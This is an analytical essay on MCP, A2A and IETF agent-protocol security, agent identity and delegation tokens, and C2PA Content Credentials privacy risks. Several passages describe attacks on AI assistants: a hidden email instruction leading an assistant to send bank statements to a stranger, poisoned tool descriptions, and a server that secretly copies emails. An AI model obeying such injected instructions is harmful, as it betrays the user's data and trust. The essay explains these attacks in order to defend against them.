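OAuth doesn't protect the computer that runs a local server. To start the server, the host runs a command from a settings file, and MCP's official software development kits pass that command to the operating system without checking it. Anyone who can change the settings can therefore make the computer run any program.

In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported this as a fundamental flaw in MCP. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* says the company's researchers found several ways to alter the settings in popular AI products, and in some cases ran commands on live services. The company wanted Anthropic to change the official kits so that they would run only approved commands, or only servers described in a published manifest. Either change would have protected every product built with the kits.

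Anthropic declined because MCP treats the settings as trustworthy and leaves host developers to protect them. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that Anthropic changed its security guidance to recommend caution but left the design alone. According to the article, GitHub resisted OX's attacks, which shows that a careful developer can prevent them, but so many others failed that leaving the job to developers wasn't working.

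Both sides have a point. A program designed to start other programs will always be dangerous if an attacker controls its instructions, and a list of approved commands doesn't fully solve the problem. The researchers got around such a list in one of the products OX reported as vulnerable. But safe defaults matter most when many developers are inexperienced, and Anthropic could have blocked unchecked commands unless developers deliberately enabled them, as OX also suggested. MCP was already moving in this direction. Auth0 (2026) describes the November 2025 revision as asking clients to get the user's explicit consent before installing or running a local server.

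Bucknall and colleagues explain that the manifest proposal would have broken existing servers, because no local server could have started until its author published a manifest. Client developers would also have had to enforce the new rule. Seventeen months after launch, enough servers and clients were already in use to make a safer default hard to adopt. This is some evidence of lock-in, but it isn't conclusive, because Anthropic's stated objection was about who should be responsible, and three months later the project accepted a breaking change to how remote servers communicate.

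### A2A and its rivals

Suppose Ana's assistant uses A2A to have a travel company's agent book her a train ticket. The assistant reads the agent's card, then sends the agent a task. The two can exchange messages during the task, for example to ask which departure Ana prefers, and the company's agent returns the ticket as the finished product.

Google's A2A uses OAuth to let agents authenticate each other and signed tokens to carry permissions. Anthropic had left authentication unresolved when it launched MCP five months earlier. But including authentication early did not settle how much authority each agent should get. In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) find that A2A doesn't strictly limit how long tokens last, even for sensitive operations, so a stolen token may remain usable long after the theft. They also find that the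 tokens are usually too broad. A token that Ana's assistant needs to book one train might also let its holder cancel her other trips.

Anbiaee and colleagues compare MCP and A2A with two less developed protocols. In Agora, agents agree on how to communicate by exchanging documents that describe the method. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) gives agents cryptographic identities that don't depend on a central authority. These help establish which agent is sending a message, but agents describe their own abilities, so a malicious one can claim skills it doesn't have to attract work. ARC similarly identified email forwarders but couldn't show that what they reported was true.

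Anbiaee and colleagues compare the protocols on twelve weaknesses, such as missing identity checks and old permissions that survive an update. They rate the likelihood and harm of each weakness from 1 to 3 and multiply the two, counting a result of 6 or 9 as high risk. They base the ratings on the protocols' designs and their own judgement because there are few public deployments. The scores help identify missing safeguards, but they don't measure how often attackers exploit the weaknesses.

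One weakness they find in MCP is that clients identify servers and tools by name and description, without cryptographic proof. If two servers offer tools with similar names, the assistant may call the wrong one and hand it private data. The protocol could fix this by requiring proof of which server provides each tool.

### The IETF's attempt

The IETF has also considered writing standards for agents, and on 23 July 2026 it held a meeting in Vienna to decide whether to form a working group called agentproto. The group would have designed a layer between the network and protocols such as MCP and A2A, to keep track of long tasks that involve several agents. For example, if Ana told her assistant to cancel a hotel but keep the flight, the instruction would have to reach every agent working on the trip. The group would have left identity and authorization to other IETF groups.

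The IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record non-binding polls in which participants favoured forming a group by 154 to 51 but rejected the proposed scope by 124 to 38.

Some thought the scope was too wide. Stephen Farrell argued that the authorization information agents would have to pass along was very complicated, and that nobody had demonstrated a safe way to handle it. He suggested waiting until someone did. Brian Trammell wanted the smallest set of features that would support what was new about agents. Others thought the scope left out too much. Altanai Bisht objected to excluding the security of agents' behaviour altogether, and wanted the protocol to carry signals that would help applications detect misuse.

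Santosh Pallagatti asked why the people behind MCP and A2A, which already manage context at scale, would rebuild them on top of a new IETF layer. The minutes don't record a convincing answer, though someone from the MCP project had proposed changes to the group's charter, which suggests some willingness to cooperate. At the end of the meeting, the chairs took the discussion of scope back to the mailing list.

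The poll was less encouraging than the argument about scope, because 137 people were willing to write or review drafts but only 42 were willing to implement the protocols. OSI also had plenty of people to write its standards, but most of its protocols were never widely used.

### Faults that a protocol can't fix

Better protocol rules could address most of the faults described so far. A protocol can require a login, tie a token to one server and make a tool's provider prove its identity. It can do much less to stop a model from following instructions from the wrong person, as happens in tool poisoning.

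Suppose Ana asks her assistant to summarise her email. The mail server returns her messages, and one contains a hidden instruction to send her bank statements to a stranger. If the assistant follows it, every check described above still passes, because the assistant is genuine, its token is valid, and it sends the request to the right server. Similarly, a criminal with an employee's stolen password can send email that passes DMARC.

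The protocol can reduce the damage by limiting what the assistant may do. If Ana has allowed it only to read her mail, the server will refuse to send anything and will name the missing permission. The client can then ask Ana to grant that permission, which gives her a chance to notice that something is wrong.

But this protection tends to weaken with use. Under the July 2026 rules, a client that asks for a new permission should also request its earlier ones again, so that it doesn't lose access it may still need. If Ana lets her assistant send one message in March, it may still have that permission when it reads the malicious email in June. If a server doesn't specify which permissions a request needs, the client asks at the start for everything on the server's list. Under the rules, this list should now contain only the basic permissions, but the rules can't force developers to keep it short.

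A login also can't protect Ana from a trusted server that later turns malicious. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark that earned a good reputation over 15 versions and then began secretly copying users' emails to an outside address. A signature on each version would have shown who published it, but somebody would still have had to read the code to find the change. MCP's official registry, a public catalogue of servers, has postponed code scanning and defences against poisoned tool descriptions. Zhou and colleagues cite a study that found such descriptions in 5.5 percent of 1,899 servers.

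## Agent identity: what has to be decided early

MCP's login rules let a server check that a token was meant for it and came from a login service it trusts. They don't define what it means to identify an agent. Thousands of copies of the same program may be running for thousands of people, and any copy may hand part of its work to an agent run by another company.

### Four things an identifier might name

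Suppose Ana asks a travel company's AI agent to book her a hotel in Vienna for no more than 600 dollars. The agent finds a room for 480 dollars and hires a subagent, run by a payment company, to pay for it. Ana's bank then receives a request to pay the hotel. An identifier in that request could name any of these:

- the software, such as version 3 of the travel company's booking agent
- the running instance, meaning the copy that the company started this morning for Ana
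- the responsible person or company, which could be Ana, the travel company or the payment company
- the authority granted, here to pay one hotel 480 dollars

The bank needs each kind of information about an agent for a different purpose. If version 3 has a dangerous bug, the bank may want to block every copy of it. If a malicious web page has taken over Ana's copy, the bank should stop that copy and leave other customers' agents alone. In a dispute over a refund, it needs a person or company to hold responsible. To decide whether to make the payment, it needs to know what the agent is authorized to do.

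Existing standards don't always distinguish a piece of software from one running copy of it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that engineers at the IETF's latest meeting, in San Francisco, discussed which of the two an OAuth client ID identifies. People have often been vague about this, which mattered less when an application was a single website than it does when one agent can start fifty others.

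### What the bank can check

The simplest arrangement is for Ana to give the travel agent her bank password and for the agent to pass it to the subagent. To the bank, the subagent's login looks like Ana's. If the subagent then tries to send 5,000 dollars to a stranger, the bank has no record of a lower limit. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes giving passwords to agents as already common.

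The travel company could instead get a long-lived key from the bank and share it with all its agents and with the payment company. The bank can check that a request came with this key, but it can't tell the company from a thief who has copied the key. It also can't verify the sender's claim that the payment is for Ana.

A delegated token that narrows at each step gives the bank much more to check:

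1. Ana logs in at her bank and allows the travel agent to pay for a hotel, up to 600 dollars, until Friday. The bank's authorization server issues a token that names both Ana and the agent.
2. The agent finds the room, presents its token and asks for a narrower one. The new token would let the subagent pay this hotel 480 dollars within the next ten minutes.
3. The authorization server checks that the new permission falls within the old one. It ties the new token to a secret key that only the subagent holds.
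4. The subagent sends the bank the token and proves that it holds the key.
5. The bank checks the token, the proof, the hotel and the amount, then pays.

| What the bank wants to know | Ana's password | Shared key | Delegated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the payment for? | Apparently Ana | Only the sender's word | Ana, who approved it at the bank |
| Which software sent the request? | Unknown | Something that has the key | The payment company's subagent |
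| Which running copy? | Unknown | Unknown | Known if each copy has its own identifier |
| What may the sender do? | Anything Ana can | Anything the key allows | Pay this hotel 480 dollars |
| How can the bank stop it? | Make Ana change her password | Cancel the key for every customer | Cancel one token or let it expire |

The token's short life also limits how long a thief can use it. If a thief is equally likely to steal a credential at any point in its life, he has on average half that life left to use it, which is five minutes for a ten-minute token and six months for a one-year key. He would also need the subagent's secret key to use the token.

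But the bank still can't tell whether the travel agent interpreted Ana's request correctly. If it booked a room in Vienna, Virginia, by mistake, the payment would pass every check.

### Reusing what companies already have

Most of this is possible with existing standards or extensions of them, as *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) sets out to show. This IETF draft from July 2026, whose authors come from Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, among others, treats an agent as a "workload", a running piece of software of the kind that large companies already identify automatically.

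Each agent gets exactly one identifier and short-lived credentials to prove the identifier is its own. Before issuing the credentials, a company can check where the agent is running and whether anyone has altered its software. The credentials must never reach the agent's language model, because a malicious instruction could make the model reveal them.

The draft uses OAuth for permissions. A token names the agent and the user in separate fields, and a service must consider both. As under MCP's rules, a tool shouldn't pass on the token it received, so it exchanges it for a new one to call another service. If Ana has to approve something during a task, the authorization server has to record her approval and issue a permission for it, because a service can't verify that she clicked "yes" in the agent's window.

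Kasselman and colleagues don't cover how an agent should turn a request like "book me a hotel in Vienna" into a list of permissions. They say that asking for approval halfway through a task may need further design work.

Some of OAuth's maintainers doubt that it can handle delegation between agents. At a June 2026 meeting recorded in the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher presented 32 drafts on agents and delegation submitted in six months. Seven were about how delegation should work, and several authors were using the name AIP for different proposals. Fletcher wanted a way to describe delegation in more detail than OAuth's present fields allow. Under the 2020 token exchange standard, a token can list earlier agents in a chain, but a service must base its decision on the current agent and treat the others as information only. The bank could see that a suspicious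 agent had delegated to the subagent, but it could not act on that under the standard.

Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, said it lacked the right foundation for agents and was working on an alternative called AAuth, which had three deployments. Kasselman expected some of the work to take nearly a decade because companies would have to replace infrastructure. Another participant complained that people were proposing solutions before they had agreed on the problem.

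This is a good reason not to fix a complete delegation format now. In terms of the earlier calculation, the chance of choosing a wrong design is high. People disagree much less about whether agents should have their own identities, separate from their users'.

### Signed web requests and shared audit records

Many agents visit ordinary websites, where they have no account and no token. An IETF working group is developing Web Bot Auth for this case. It works much like DKIM, with the agent's operator signing each web request. The website can identify the operator, but not the person the agent is working for.

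A website and a bot operator can use Web Bot Auth without waiting for anyone else, so it should be relatively easy to add late. But people's browsers don't sign their requests, so websites can't refuse all unsigned ones, and a malicious bot can leave the signature off.

Honest operators may also have a reason not to sign. Flanagan points out that an agent that compares prices and buys without seeing an advertisement threatens some websites' business models. If websites use signatures to block such agents, identifying an agent harms its operator, and wider adoption will not fix that.

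When agents from several organisations work on one task, each organisation may keep good logs, but there is no standard way to connect them and reconstruct what happened. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) proposed an IETF working group to define a common record format and a way to pass "audit context" from one system to the next. The context could travel in a web request's header and perhaps also inside tokens. An investigator should then be able to find out who started an action, under what authority, and how the permissions changed along the way.

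The proposal dates from May 2026, and engineers held a session on it at the San Francisco meeting. It reuses several existing standards, including OAuth's token exchange, and only the record format would be entirely new.

### NIST starts inside the company

NIST began its own project with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which was open for comment from February to April. The paper consists mostly of questions. Should an agent's identity last or change with each task? How can an agent prove it has authority for a particular action? How can a company link that action to a human's approval and make the log hard to alter?

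In its comments on the paper, the identity company SpruceID said that an agent's identity should last and belong to an organisation, while its permissions should expire when the task ends. It also wanted every agent to be traceable through a chain of delegation to a responsible legal person.

Booth and colleagues limited the first stage to agents used inside organisations, where one owner can control both the agents and the systems they use, and left outside agents from untrusted sources for later. This is a sensible place to start, but a company that runs its own agents can usually change its identity system later by ordering everyone to switch, as ARPANET's sponsor did. Decisions about agents that deal with strangers, like Ana's, are the hardest to reverse.

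Even a single owner can struggle to establish its agents' identities. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the US government doesn't yet have a unified system for doing so across its agencies, according to the intelligence official Doug Cossa.

NIST based the August post on the public comments and talks with companies. It wrote that early users of agents were repeating a familiar pattern by putting features ahead of security. Besides shared passwords and long-lived keys, it warned against overly broad permissions, running agents under a person's own computer account, and relying too much on human approval. People who get constant requests learn to click "allow" without reading them, so the record of their consent means little.

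NIST thinks existing standards already cover many uses inside companies. Consumer agents are harder, because a shop or bank doesn't control the customer's agent and may not be able to tell it apart from the customer. Work on credentials that link a consumer's agent to its user is at an early stage. In the meantime, people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

In August NIST said its next post would turn from bad practices to the principles a durable design needs. It published a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, in October (Booth, 2026).

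### The case for carrying the evidence from the start

The argument for deciding early is strongest where a service needs information that only an earlier agent in the chain has. Suppose the travel company discovers that version 3 of its agent obeys instructions hidden in hotel reviews. Ana's bank has issued 200 tokens to the payment company's subagents, 30 of them on behalf of version 3. The bank can cancel just those 30 if each token lists the chain of agents that led to it. If the tokens identify only the subagent, it has to cancel all 200 or none.

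Tracing an incident depends on the same information. If Ana complains that she never wanted this hotel, an investigator has to compare what she approved, what the travel agent asked for and what the subagent did. If the travel agent's record is missing, the two companies could end up blaming each other. Kotz's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* describes two industry groups that also want records of agents' purchases to clearly separate what a person intended from what the agent did.

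As with BGPsec, one participant can lose the evidence for everyone after it. But unlike a network, Ana's bank issues the tokens, so it can write the chain into them itself and refuse any request without a chain. Within a single authorization server, the bank could add this protection later without waiting for others to adopt it.

The difficulty comes when a task involves several authorization servers. The travel company may use one, the payment company another and the bank a third. At each handoff, the next server issues a new token based on the previous one, and it can easily leave out the earlier history, which the bank then can't restore. A common rule for what information must carry over between servers is therefore more urgent than a rule for what happens within one company.

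### What the chain reveals about Ana

Audit records that help an investigator could also help someone spy on Ana. Kasselman and colleagues require these records to include the agent's identifier, the user if there is one, the service, the requested action and the time. One record is fairly harmless, but combined records from a pharmacy, a job site and a hotel show what Ana is trying to do over time.

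Flanagan argues that an agent's requests can expose more about a person than web tracking does. Tracking might show that she looked at flights. Her instructions to her agent might also reveal that she has a medical condition, can't spend much, and is going to a job interview that her employer doesn't know about. The airline needs only a small part of this, but the agent may pass all of it along to explain its request.

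The danger grows if an agent uses the same identifier everywhere. If the pharmacy and the job site both know Ana's agent as number 7319, they can match their records even if neither knows her name. OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, already allows a person to have a different identifier at each service, and agents could do the same. The two companies could then no longer match their records by number, though they might still match them by other details.

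Separate numbers make it harder for services to warn each other about a dangerous agent. If the pharmacy catches number 7319 misbehaving, the job site won't recognise the same agent under another number. The travel company could solve this by keeping a private list of the agent's numbers and telling each service which one to block. It runs the agent, so it already knows where the agent has been. This works if the company is honest, but a malicious operator wouldn't help services block its own agent.

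Kasselman and colleagues recommend putting as little personal information in tokens as possible. One method is to make the token a meaningless string, which a service sends to the authorization server to find out what the token permits. The service learns less about Ana, but the authorization server learns where and when her agent uses the token. If a few large companies ran most authorization servers, they would see a great deal of this activity.

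These are good reasons to be careful about what the chain carries, but they don't justify having no chain. A service can often check authority without learning a person's identity. The hotel needs to know that someone will pay for the room, and the payment company needs to know the amount and the recipient. Neither needs to know why Ana is going to Vienna. Each company could keep its own record under a random transaction number, and an investigator with a good reason could request the records from each company in turn. Tracing would be slower, and some records might be lost if a company went out of business.

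### Who gets onto the list

A register of agents could give services a contact for each agent and a quick way to check whether its approval has been revoked. According to Forkast's *What Is Agent Identity*, a discussion draft from US senator Mark Warner suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, maintain a register of trusted agents.

If services refuse unregistered agents, the cost of registering can shut out small developers. Suppose registration requires a security review that costs 20,000 dollars. A company with a million users pays two cents per user, while a student whose agent has 500 users pays 40 dollars per user. The student may give up, or tell users to let the agent log in with their passwords, which would make the agent harder to identify even though the rule was meant to improve identification.

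A register could accept anyone who controls a domain, as MCP does with its newer client IDs. A domain costs a few dollars and requires nobody's permission, so criminals could register too. Services would have to judge agents by their record, as email providers judge domains, and new developers would start without one. SpruceID's requirement for a responsible legal person falls in between, since it would exclude people who publish software anonymously but not small companies.

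The concern that registers of agents could exclude small developers follows from the cost of registering and the number of services that require it. It is not based on evidence that registers have excluded them. If services consulted a register only for risky actions, such as large payments, a student could still build an agent that looks up train times without registering it.

### Which choices would be hard to undo

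The table sorts the main choices by who would have to cooperate to change them later.

| Choice | Who would have to change | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How long a token lasts and what it allows | The service that issues it | Low |
| How a company stores its own logs | That company | Low |
| Whether websites check signed requests | Each website and operator, separately | Fairly low |
| Whether an identifier names the software or one running copy | Services that use it in block lists and logs | Moderate |
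| Whether services require an agent to be on a register | Every service that requires it, probably against the wishes of listed companies | Fairly high |
| What evidence survives when a task crosses between organisations | Every organisation in the chain | High |
| Whether agents use the same identifier everywhere | All services, which would still have their old records | High, and partly impossible |
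| Whether agents may log in as their users | Every service and many of its customers | High |

Designers can limit the damage from a wrong choice between identifying the software and identifying the instance by giving each its own field. A service that needs only one can ignore the other. Linkable identifiers differ from the usual lock-in because changing the protocol would protect only future requests. A data broker that had already matched Ana's pharmacy and job searches would still have the result.

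Designers should therefore decide early that an agent has an identity separate from its user's, that evidence of delegation stays with a request as it passes between systems, and that identifiers differ between services by default. They can leave the vocabulary of permissions and the details of audit records until they have seen more agents in use.

It may already be getting too late to decide whether agents can log in with people's passwords. If Ana's bank decides next year that agents must use delegated tokens, it will have to find the agents that are logging in as customers. It can't easily tell them from the customers, so it won't know how many people the rule would cut off.

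## Content Credentials: how they work and the privacy choices written into them

A signed record of where a photograph came from can expose the photographer, much as an agent's audit records can expose Ana. C2PA, the coalition behind the standard for such records, formed in 2021. WITNESS, a human rights group that helps people document abuses on video, joined at the start and led a study of how the standard might harm people. The study gave the standard's designers a list of likely harms years before the first major deployments in 2025. The list included most of the problems that critics describe today, but the coalition addressed only some of those harms with binding rules and the rest with advice.

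### One photograph and two manifests

Suppose Ana photographs police hitting a protester. Her camera supports Content Credentials, so it does three more things after taking the picture:

1. It writes statements about the picture, called assertions, such as the camera model, the time and perhaps the location.
2. It calculates a hash of the image, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one pixel, and adds this to the assertions.
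3. It lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs the claim with its secret key.

*Content Credentials*, C2PA's technical specification, defines a manifest as the assertions, claim and signature together. The camera usually stores the manifest inside the image file.

Ana sends the file to a newspaper, where an editor crops the picture. The editing software checks the camera's manifest against the original image. It then adds a second manifest, which records the crop, contains a hash of the new image and carries the software's own signature.

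A reader's app can now check the published picture. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025), a report for the nonprofit World Privacy Forum, lists three results. A manifest is well-formed if its structure is correct, valid if the signature and hashes also match, and trusted if the signer's certificate comes from an authority on a trust list. C2PA manages a list of authorities that certify cameras and software, much as browser makers keep lists of certificate authorities.

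The reader has only the cropped picture, so the app can't compare the camera's hash with the original. According to C2PA's explainer for the public, this is why the editing software records the result of its own check. The reader has to trust that software, much as email providers using ARC had to trust forwarders. Unlike ARC, C2PA has a shared trust list to help with this, but a listed program can still make mistakes.

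Every check would still pass if Ana had staged the scene with friends, so passing doesn't establish that the picture isn't misleading. The record can also have gaps. If someone crops the picture with software that doesn't support Content Credentials, the next program that signs it will sign the cropped version without recording the crop.

### Finding a lost manifest

Many services remove extra data, including the manifest, from uploaded files. The hash can't be used to find the manifest again, because compressing the picture changes the hash. C2PA therefore also allows "soft bindings", which survive small changes to the image. One kind is an invisible watermark, a pattern hidden in the pixels. The other is a fingerprint, a code calculated from how the picture looks, so that similar pictures have similar codes.

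*Harms Modelling in the C2PA*, Castellanos Rivadeneira's presentation about WITNESS's study, describes how a fingerprint lookup works. The reader's app calculates the picture's fingerprint and sends it to a lookup service, which searches a database of manifests and small copies of the pictures. The app then shows the reader the closest match to confirm. C2PA recommends this human check because a fingerprint can match the wrong picture.

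A recovered manifest is weaker evidence than an embedded one because the reader relies on a resemblance instead of an exact hash. Recovery also depends on someone keeping a database of manifests, which may include details that Ana later wants to delete.

### The study of harms

In *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards*, Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory (2025) describe how WITNESS, their employer, influenced the coalition. WITNESS first helped write guiding principles that included privacy and a review for possible abuse. When a proposed feature threatened privacy, WITNESS could point to a principle that every member had accepted instead of arguing for privacy from the beginning. It also pressed for a Threats and Harms Task Force, which it co-chairs.

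The task force adapted a method from Microsoft and another from BSR, an organisation that advises companies on human rights. Before version 1.0 of the standard came out in December 2021, the task force consulted outside groups that the standard might affect, especially those that technology designers often leave out. WITNESS later held consultations in Nairobi, Bogotá, São Paulo and Bangkok.

By 2025 the assessment listed 38 possible harms in four categories: loss of access to important services, violations of human rights, damage to society and democracy, and physical or emotional harm. The task force rated each one for severity, likelihood and three other qualities. The table gives some of the ratings from the June 2024 version (C2PA, 2024).

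| Possible harm | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| People distrust genuine pictures that lack Content Credentials | High | High |
| Small news outlets that can't provide them lose credibility | High | High |
| A creator accidentally loses anonymity | High | High |
| Someone tracks people who open records stored online | Moderate | High |
| Information that a creator deleted remains available | Moderate | High |
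| A government uses stored records to enforce restrictive speech laws | High | Low to moderate |

These ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, but they are unusually frank for a document that a coalition of technology and media companies published about its own product.

### How the principles became rules

Three of the resulting protections matter most for someone like Ana.

| Protection | What the standard provides | Limit |
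|---|---|---|
| Nobody has to reveal their identity | The camera or software signs, and the core assertions can't contain explicit personal information | An optional extension can add a name |
| People can remove sensitive information | An editor can delete an assertion, and the new manifest records the deletion | Some assertions can't be deleted, and old copies may survive |
| Creators decide what to share | Using the standard is optional, and so are soft bindings | Consent screens and previews are only recommended |

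Since version 2.0 of the standard, published in January 2024, the signature has identified only the tool. Version 1.0 let people sign anonymously or under a pseudonym, but it also let them put personal credentials in the core record. The standard also separates "created" assertions, which the tool makes itself, from "gathered" ones, which come from elsewhere, such as a caption Ana typed.

Some creators want their names on their work, and readers often want to know which news organisation published a picture. For both needs, C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* points to the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), a separate group that first met in February 2024. Under CAWG's rules, Ana could sign an identity assertion that links her to the photograph and any other assertions she chooses. The software would then include her identity assertion in the manifest.

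Version 2.0 made independent signing harder. C2PA's 2021 list of remedies said that people without access to certificates could make their own, but the 2024 list drops that remedy. Ana can still sign with a certificate she made herself, but the result won't count as trusted unless the reader's app already has her certificate. C2PA acknowledges in its document on harms that the trust list may raise barriers for small organisations and individuals.

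The newspaper can delete sensitive information, such as the assertion that contains Ana's location. This doesn't break the camera's signature, because the signed claim contains a hash of each assertion, not the assertion itself. Readers can see from the second manifest that something is missing. But the newspaper can't delete the list of edits in this way. According to C2PA (2024), removing an edit from the list makes the manifest invalid unless someone signs a new claim.

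If the camera had already sent its manifest to an online database before the deletion, a reader who looks up the published picture by its fingerprint may find that first manifest, with Ana's location still in it. The standard doesn't require anyone to store manifests online. C2PA recommends that database operators let creators delete their records, but operators can ignore the recommendation.

User choice depends even more on recommendations. C2PA advises toolmakers to ask for consent before recording anything and to show creators what a record will contain. A product can ignore both and still produce a valid manifest.

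### How the protections can fail

Kaye and Dixon warn that companies that implement the standard may override its privacy guidance. A manifest can include latitude, longitude and altitude, the exact time, and the make of the lens. The label readers see usually shows only a little of this, but every compatible system that handles the file can read whatever has not been deleted. Kaye and Dixon also report that some users want creators' names to stay attached permanently, while others disagree.

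In July 2026 WITNESS published its own warning, *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*. The report uses seven invented scenarios, several of which are quoted in Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*. In one, a documentary filmmaker uses software with Content Credentials because her distributors require it. By default, the software uses the CAWG extension to add the name and email address she entered at installation to every file, and the setting that turns this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. She later films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise and tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, but the file contains her name.

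The name in this story comes from an optional extension that the software company made hard to notice. The core standard works as its designers intended, and no attacker has to break anything.

A person's work can also reveal who they are without containing a name. Suppose 5,000 people in a country use the same camera app, and an investigator knows that one of them took three particular photographs. The investigator also has phone location records. If each user had a 1 in 50 chance of being near the first scene at the right time, about 100 other people remain as suspects. A second photograph from somewhere else reduces them to about two, and a third will probably leave only the photographer. (This assumes that the users move around independently, which friends at the same protest would not.)

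In another scenario, a human rights organisation leaves its name off footage from a war zone but publishes footage from safer places under its own name, using the same specialised tool for both. Both sets of footage carry the tool's signature, and so few people in the region use the tool that a government can work out who filmed the war.

Readers' privacy is at risk too. An app that checks a picture may contact an outside server, which can record the reader's IP address, the time and which picture was checked. WITNESS says the standard doesn't require the app to tell the reader, ask for consent or offer a way to refuse.

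Finally, a government could require journalists to register and attach their names before publishing. It would not have to change the standard, which already includes optional identity assertions. WITNESS thinks a well-meaning regulator may be the more likely near-term danger, because disclosure laws can make Content Credentials compulsory without lawmakers considering what else the credentials reveal.

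The scenarios are evidence that these harms are possible, but not that they are common. The filmmaker's scenario is the most convincing because it requires only a bad default setting and a busy user. The war-zone scenario requires a determined government and a tool with very few users, but the people in it have much more to lose.

### The coalition's position

According to C2PA's explainer, the core standard protects privacy by leaving out the identity of people and organisations. Users can add names through extensions, but "should be aware of the privacy implications". Content Credentials are optional, and C2PA doesn't intend for people to automatically trust pictures less if they lack them.

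In its document on harms, the coalition also concedes that tools may disclose information accidentally, that deleted information may resurface and that governments may use the system for surveillance. It argues that it cannot address every harm because the standard has so many uses, so the companies building products must deal with some of them.

This is a good answer to the concern about governments, because a state that can make journalists register can also make them put their names in captions, and no file format will prevent that. It is a poor answer to the filmmaker's problem, because telling users to be aware of a risk doesn't help someone who never saw the setting. C2PA also has some influence over the tools, since it decides which authorities may certify them.

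### Hiding the signer

A certificate without a name can still identify a photographer if she uses it repeatedly. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, points out that viewers can tell when two pictures carry the same certificate, and that an issuing authority can always recognise a certificate it issued. The table compares the four remedies he considers.

| Method | Can viewers link two pictures? | Can the issuer trace the signer? | Does the current standard support it? |
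|---|---|---|---|
| A certificate the signer made | Yes | There is no issuer | Yes |
| A new certificate for each picture | No | Yes | Yes |
| BBS signatures | No | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | No | Partly |

A self-made certificate suits an artist who wants a recognisable pseudonym, but it can't prove that the signer works for a particular news agency. Google's Pixel 10 phone uses a new certificate for each picture. This stops strangers from linking a person's photographs, but it doesn't protect that person if a government forces the issuer to hand over its records.

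BBS signatures let a person reveal only part of a credential. Suppose a news agency gives Ana a credential with her name, job and employer. She can attach proof that she works for the agency to her photograph without revealing her name or job. The agency can't tell which of its photographers made the proof, so no court can force it to identify her.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Ana's camera first signs the picture as usual. Software then replaces the certificate with a proof that the picture hasn't changed since signing and that the certificate was valid and came from a trusted authority. The proof leaves out the certificate's serial number and public key, which could identify the camera.

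Paquin has built prototypes of the last two methods. He considers the zero-knowledge proof very promising because cameras and certificate authorities can keep their existing keys. But current verification apps would need updates to read the resulting file.

Hiding the certificate makes it harder to block a camera whose key someone has stolen, and *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, 2026) already advises against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence. Hiding the certificate would also protect the privacy of a photographer whose pictures share one, but not that of the filmmaker, whose name is in a separate assertion. The war-zone footage could still reveal its source if the manifest described the tool.

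### Turning advice into requirements

Most of these problems were foreseen, so a better forecast would probably not have prevented them. Soon after version 1.0 appeared, WITNESS warned that toolmakers could still demand personal identifiers. The 2024 assessment also listed accidental disclosure, the tracking of viewers, and laws that force journalists to identify themselves. One exception was identification through a shared tool, which the assessment covered only in general terms. The study's main weakness was that the task force could recommend good defaults but couldn't make companies adopt them.

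C2PA could now require toolmakers to leave names out of manifests unless the user asks for them. In June 2025 it opened a conformance programme, which certifies products so that their manifests can count as trusted, and most toolmakers will want that status. WITNESS also wants an independent body to examine products that follow the technical rules but harm people, with the power to recommend revoking their certificates. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory described this body as still an idea in 2025.

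Extra requirements could exclude small toolmakers, which the assessment also lists as a harm. That is a good reason not to require expensive audits, but changing a default setting costs very little.

Version 2.0 also complicates the argument for building in safety early. The coalition removed personal identity from the core two years after version 1.0, so the first design didn't have to be right. The change was fairly easy because few products used the standard yet. C2PA lists the change as a protection against several of the harms, but that doesn't prove the study caused it.

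Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory admit that few standards bodies would give a human rights group such an early role, and that it is too soon to know whether companies will put the recommendations ahead of commercial interests. Waiting to find out is risky because, as with linkable agent identifiers, a later fix can't remove from circulation the names that people have already shared.

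## Content Credentials: security findings, deployment and legal mandates

The filmmaker in WITNESS's scenario loses her anonymity even though Content Credentials work as designed. In April 2026, researchers reported that flaws in the checks can also make a reader's app accept a record it should reject. Two of the flaws came from attempts to protect privacy. Less than four months later, laws in the European Union and California began requiring AI companies to mark what their systems produce, and C2PA's standard is an obvious way to comply.

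### Five goals and a harsh verdict

Golaszewski and colleagues, who include a researcher at the US National Security Agency, studied version 2.2 of the specification, several validators (apps that check records) and C2PA's conformance programme. They also modelled the protocol mathematically to work out what a camera and a validator must agree on when a check succeeds. They judged C2PA against two goals it had set itself and three that they considered essential.

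| Goal | Set by | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Detect changes to the signed record | C2PA | Validators can accept a stolen key |
| Detect changes to the protected part of the file | C2PA | Validators can accept a stolen key |
| Agree on when the file was signed | The researchers | Someone can replace the timestamp |
| Get the same answer from every validator | The researchers | Validators contradict each other |
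| Detect changes to any part of the file | The researchers | Some parts have no protection |

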